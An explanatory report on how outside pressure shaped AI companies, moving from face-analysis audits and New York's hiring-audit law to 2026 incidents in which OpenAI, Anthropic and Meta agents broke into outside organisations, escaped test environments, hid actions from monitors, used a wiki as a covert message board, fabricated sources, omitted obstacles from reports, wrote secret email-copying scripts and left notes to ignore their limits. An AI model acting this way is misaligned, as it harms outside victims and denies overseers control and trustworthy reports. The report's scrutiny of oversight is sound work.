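Outsiders put pressure on AI companies and their customers well before any agent broke out of a test. Two early cases are old enough to show what happened afterwards. In one, researchers named companies whose software had done badly in their test. In the other, a city ordered employers to publish audits of their hiring software.

### Face analysis software

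In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photo. They used pictures of African and European members of parliament, chosen to include enough women and enough people with dark skin. All three made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women. In February 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru published the results and named the companies: IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii.

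Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August and published the comparison in 2019. They added programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had left out. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each program's highest and lowest error rates among the groups tested.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
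| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

Publicity probably explains much of the improvement. IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they released their new versions, while Amazon and Kairos still had gaps about as large as those the named companies had started with. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they too may have improved from an even worse start.

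IBM repeated the test itself and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers its program gave with more than 99% confidence, so a reader who relied on the company's figure would have thought the problem nearly solved.

The improvement did not extend far beyond the task tested. By 2020, Amazon had also faced a public test. *Saving Face*, published that year, found that Microsoft's and Amazon's software treated groups most equally when guessing gender, the task that outsiders had publicised. It warns that audits may encourage companies to improve only at the tasks auditors choose. In 2019, a US government laboratory tested 189 programs that check whether two photographs show the same person. The programs wrongly matched Asian and African-American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, depending on the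 program.

The fix also required fairly little sacrifice from IBM or Microsoft. The companies suggested that most of the improvement came from more varied training photographs. Companies gave up more in June 2020, when IBM left the face recognition market and Microsoft and Amazon stopped selling the software to police, at least for a time. But these decisions came during mass protests over racism and policing, which are a likelier cause than a test from two years earlier.

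### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has covered employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. Each year, an independent auditor must check the tool for racial and gender bias, and the employer must publish the results.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 students checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit and 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool. A wider search by other researchers found 116 audits by early November 2024.

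These low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law. The law gives each employer much freedom to decide whether its software counts as an automated tool, so an outsider can't tell an employer with no such tool from one that is ignoring the law.

Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes the possibility that employers may have published good audit results and withheld bad ones, as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts when disclosure is voluntary. Most of the published audits passed a common rule of thumb for discrimination, though other research suggested that many hiring tools would fail it. Wright and colleagues suggested that lawyers might consider breaking the law safer than publishing evidence that rejected applicants could use in court. That advice is plausible because the city's fines range up to $1,500 per violation, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more.

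The city also did little to catch offenders. In December 2025, the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and found the agency's reviews of employers inaccurate. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the agency found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17.

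According to the comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, the agency also had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. An employer could thus avoid attention by publishing nothing. The agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

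The researchers who tested face analysis programs didn't need permission, because anyone could buy access. New York relied on employers to disclose the hiring tools they used. An unreleased AI model is more like those tools, since outsiders often don't know it exists.

### Duties to look and duties to publish

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest duty to examine models. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply. Developers that sign the code promise to draw out a model's abilities as fully as a realistic attacker could, and usually to let independent outsiders test the model. Larkfield's biology test would clearly fall short of the code's standard because it allowed only one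 attempt per question and no search tool.

Under the code, developers send the detailed results to the European Commission's AI Office, not to the public. Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the Act. The Commission could not fine developers of these models under the Act until August 2026, so it is too early to say how strictly it will judge their tests.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. The state can seek penalties of up to $1m for each violation. But the law does not list the tests a plan must include, so each developer in effect decides which tests it must run, and a cautious lawyer might advise committing to only a few.

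Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Under the law, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report it under this law.

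In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet California's law and the European code. The framework applies the company's risk procedures to models it has released, but only "in some cases" to those it uses internally. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The framework may still have covered that model, since it includes internal models that could get around oversight, but the wording leaves OpenAI a good deal of discretion.

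New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. These would address the weakness the comptroller found in New York City, as long as the auditors can see more than the developer chooses to show them.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let a developer ask a private body approved by the state to certify its model, and would give developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. This would give companies a reason to examine their models, but it could also reward weak tests if certifiers competed for customers, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did.

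Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. OpenAI has since cited the Accord as one reason for its agreements with outside evaluators, according to ITPro. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI did so because it was retreating from a stronger promise Altman had made earlier that month, which the announcement did not mention.

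### What developers found in their records

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its agents had carried out the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed five days earlier. Over the next four months, developers reported other incidents, many of them older.

| Developer | What happened | When it happened | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models broke into three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | Anthropic announced it on 30 July |
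| Meta | A model broke into an outside organisation during a test | By August 2026 | Meta disclosed it in August |
| OpenAI | Agents used a German wiki as a message board | May and June 2026 | Outside researchers found it and reported it in September |
| OpenAI | Agents hid mistakes, invented sources and left themselves notes | From October 2025 | OpenAI published six reports in September |
| OpenAI | Agents' unauthorised activity involved more than 100 organisations | Various dates | OpenAI announced it on 1 October |
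| OpenAI | An agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly, but did not run them | Autumn 2026 | OpenAI published a report on 18 November |

Anthropic made its announcement nine days after OpenAI's admission. The timing suggests that the attack prompted Anthropic and then Meta to search their records, or at least to speak publicly, but it can't show which. If either company already knew about its incident, outside pressure led it to disclose the incident but not to discover it.

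According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave its model internet access, and said other companies had experienced similar incidents. Anthropic also attributed its incidents to badly configured tests. A misconfiguration explains how a model got online, but not why it then broke into someone else's systems.

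eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* names competitors that have reported incidents of this kind, and Google is not among them. Google may have contained its models better, searched and found nothing, or not searched. Its silence doesn't show which, and that is a good argument for requiring developers to report that they have looked even when they find nothing.

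The wiki incident is the most awkward for OpenAI because somebody there probably knew about it in June, but the company did not disclose it until outside researchers had found it. SiliconANGLE reports that agents first managed to write on the site on 24 May. A volunteer moderator noticed in June and began deleting their pages, and the agents made backups. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site as a person would, and the agents stopped editing the next day.

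OpenAI said it had treated misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, "largely as a research question" to discuss in research publications. That explanation is plausible for June but weaker for late August, when OpenAI published a long account of its agents' message boards and had still not disclosed this one.

The exposure led OpenAI to promise a set of rules for disclosing misalignment, which it released in mid-September with the six reports. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI conceded it had made disclosures less often than it should have. This is the clearest case of cause and effect in the sequence, because OpenAI itself named the incident that prompted the change.

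The reports were candid. During training, a version of Astra wrote notes 27 times telling itself to ignore its usual limits or not to be subservient. Another model used exposed credentials, without permission, to look for earnings figures in a California county, and made some up when it couldn't find them. A third solved a problem correctly but needed a web page to cite, so it uploaded a file and cited that. But none of these incidents was as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, and because the new rules are voluntary, OpenAI can still withhold what it chooses.

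OpenAI's wider review is harder to dismiss as a gesture, because a company practising deliberate ignorance would not have searched its old records. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026), the company is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data and expects this to take months. It had warned more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Many of these incidents were presumably minor, since OpenAI still considers the Hugging Face attack the worst it has found, but every warning identifies OpenAI to an organisation that might sue it.

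But OpenAI began this search only after a victim had exposed the worst incident. By then, not searching had become riskier, because other victims could check their own logs and anyone could ask why OpenAI had not checked its records.

### Pauses and extra monitoring

Immediately after linking its agents to the attack, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until 28 August.

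OpenAI kept working on products for customers during the August pause, and some smaller training runs continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. The company therefore seems to have lost research time but little or no immediate revenue.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause lasted 11 days and covered more of the work on its most capable models than the previous one. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its test environments. They succeeded, using previously unknown software flaws and services that OpenAI had misconfigured (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's description). OpenAI fixed the flaws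 and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

A second escape so soon after the August improvements shows that they were not enough. But OpenAI caught it, stopped more work than it had in August, and looked for further weaknesses while its models were idle. In June, by contrast, its on-call staff let a suspicious run continue.

OpenAI also greatly extended its monitoring. Automatic detectors now check a model's internal activity as it produces each word fragment, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems that examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

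Before the attack, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on its internal coding agents and main training runs. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools, and what OpenAI calls a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company.

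OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. A company that wanted only to appear careful would be unlikely to spend that much on something outsiders can't see.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work. Reassigning engineers can be costly, but a company can quietly move them back once attention fades. It is hard to give OpenAI much credit for this without figures for how many engineers moved and how long they stayed.

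While its largest training run was on hold, OpenAI gathered evidence that its models behaved well and its safeguards worked. This is close to writing a safety case before training. The company now says that its outside evaluators will complement its safety cases. But OpenAI does not need outside approval for these cases, just as none was needed for the Nimrod aircraft's.

Anthropic announced similar steps on 31 August, in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted external evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Halting evaluations prevents accidents, but it also stops the company from learning what its models can do, which would become a problem if the halt lasted.

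### Whether the changes are real

Cost, persistence and reach give different answers for different changes.

| Change | Cost | Persistence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of training, longer for the largest run | Temporary by design | Left customer products and some smaller runs alone |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days of work on its most capable models | Temporary, but training resumed without internet access | Broader than in August |
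| OpenAI's extra monitoring | About 20% more computing for the monitored work | Only a few months old | Tool use in training and tests of stronger models, and all tool use by Astra |
| OpenAI's incident reports | Bad publicity and evidence for plaintiffs | New reports followed in October and November | Only what OpenAI decides to publish |
| Anthropic's pauses | Several weeks of riskier training | Temporary | Hacking tests and riskier training only |

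OpenAI was still publishing incident reports in October, when TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* covered another set. Two days after California sued, OpenAI disclosed the scripts for copying email. If it had wanted only to manage a scandal, it could have left this incident out, because the scripts had done no harm and outsiders had no obvious way of finding them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI even suggested its own training might have caused the behaviour.

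An outside check of the monitoring was less reassuring. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that their trial review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but that they had not verified this.

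OpenAI concluded only that its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without the monitors noticing. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had found several of those.

In late September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved a planned release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after a fairly short delay.

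The replacement was not clearly better behaved than the model already on sale. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI reported that the new model scored much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its accounts of its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. The company had evidently examined the model and published unwelcome results, but it released the model anyway, so greater willingness to examine a model does not guarantee a different decision about releasing it.

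### Other reasons to change

Outside pressure changed in the summer of 2026, but OpenAI's models were also becoming more dangerous, which may have frightened its managers. In August, the company told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). It would naturally prefer that explanation, but some of the dates support it.

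On 20 July, the day before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the company had given some staff a model designed for long tasks. The model misbehaved in ways that the tests before its internal release had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on the failures. Its own experience seems to have been enough to prompt these changes, without outside pressure.

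OpenAI also said it was monitoring Astra more widely because of its own assessment of the model's hacking ability. The attack and the model's abilities probably both mattered, since a company that has just lost control of its agents will take more notice when the next model is better at hacking.

Although businesses that let AI agents into their own systems want those agents to behave well, pressure from customers is a less convincing explanation for most of the changes. OpenAI said the attack had not affected its products or customers' data, and it made the most expensive changes in research systems that customers never use.

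Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public may have encouraged it to admit incidents it already knew about. American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and shareholders can sue if they were misled. But the plan explains less well why Anthropic looked for incidents, because a company about to sell shares has less reason to search old records for problems that could lower the price.

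Employees may have pushed for changes privately, and OpenAI would not have wanted to lose its best researchers. The public letter from the three dismissed safety researchers came too late to explain what the company did in August and September. California's subpoena of 30 September also came too late to explain the first hundred warnings to other organisations, which OpenAI had sent by 26 September. But state attorneys general had already written to the company in August, so it knew officials were paying attention.

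The new laws probably did little by themselves. RAISE was not yet in force, and the audits in Illinois were more than a year away. SB 53 had applied since January, but Hugging Face and outside researchers exposed two of the most important incidents. OpenAI may have reported some incidents to the state confidentially. From 2027, California must publish anonymous summaries of the reports it receives, which may show more clearly how much companies report under the law.

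A few months is too short a time to judge whether these habits will last. Levine and colleagues could follow California's workplaces for five years after an inspection, and inspectors who returned to Boeing found that several of its reforms were weaker in practice than on paper. No developer has yet had to keep its new safeguards through a long period without an incident while a rival was about to release a better model. Monitoring will be the change most worth following, because OpenAI pays for it every day and few outsiders would notice if it covered less. METR's staff might notice, because they can see the monitoring records from OpenAI's largest training run.
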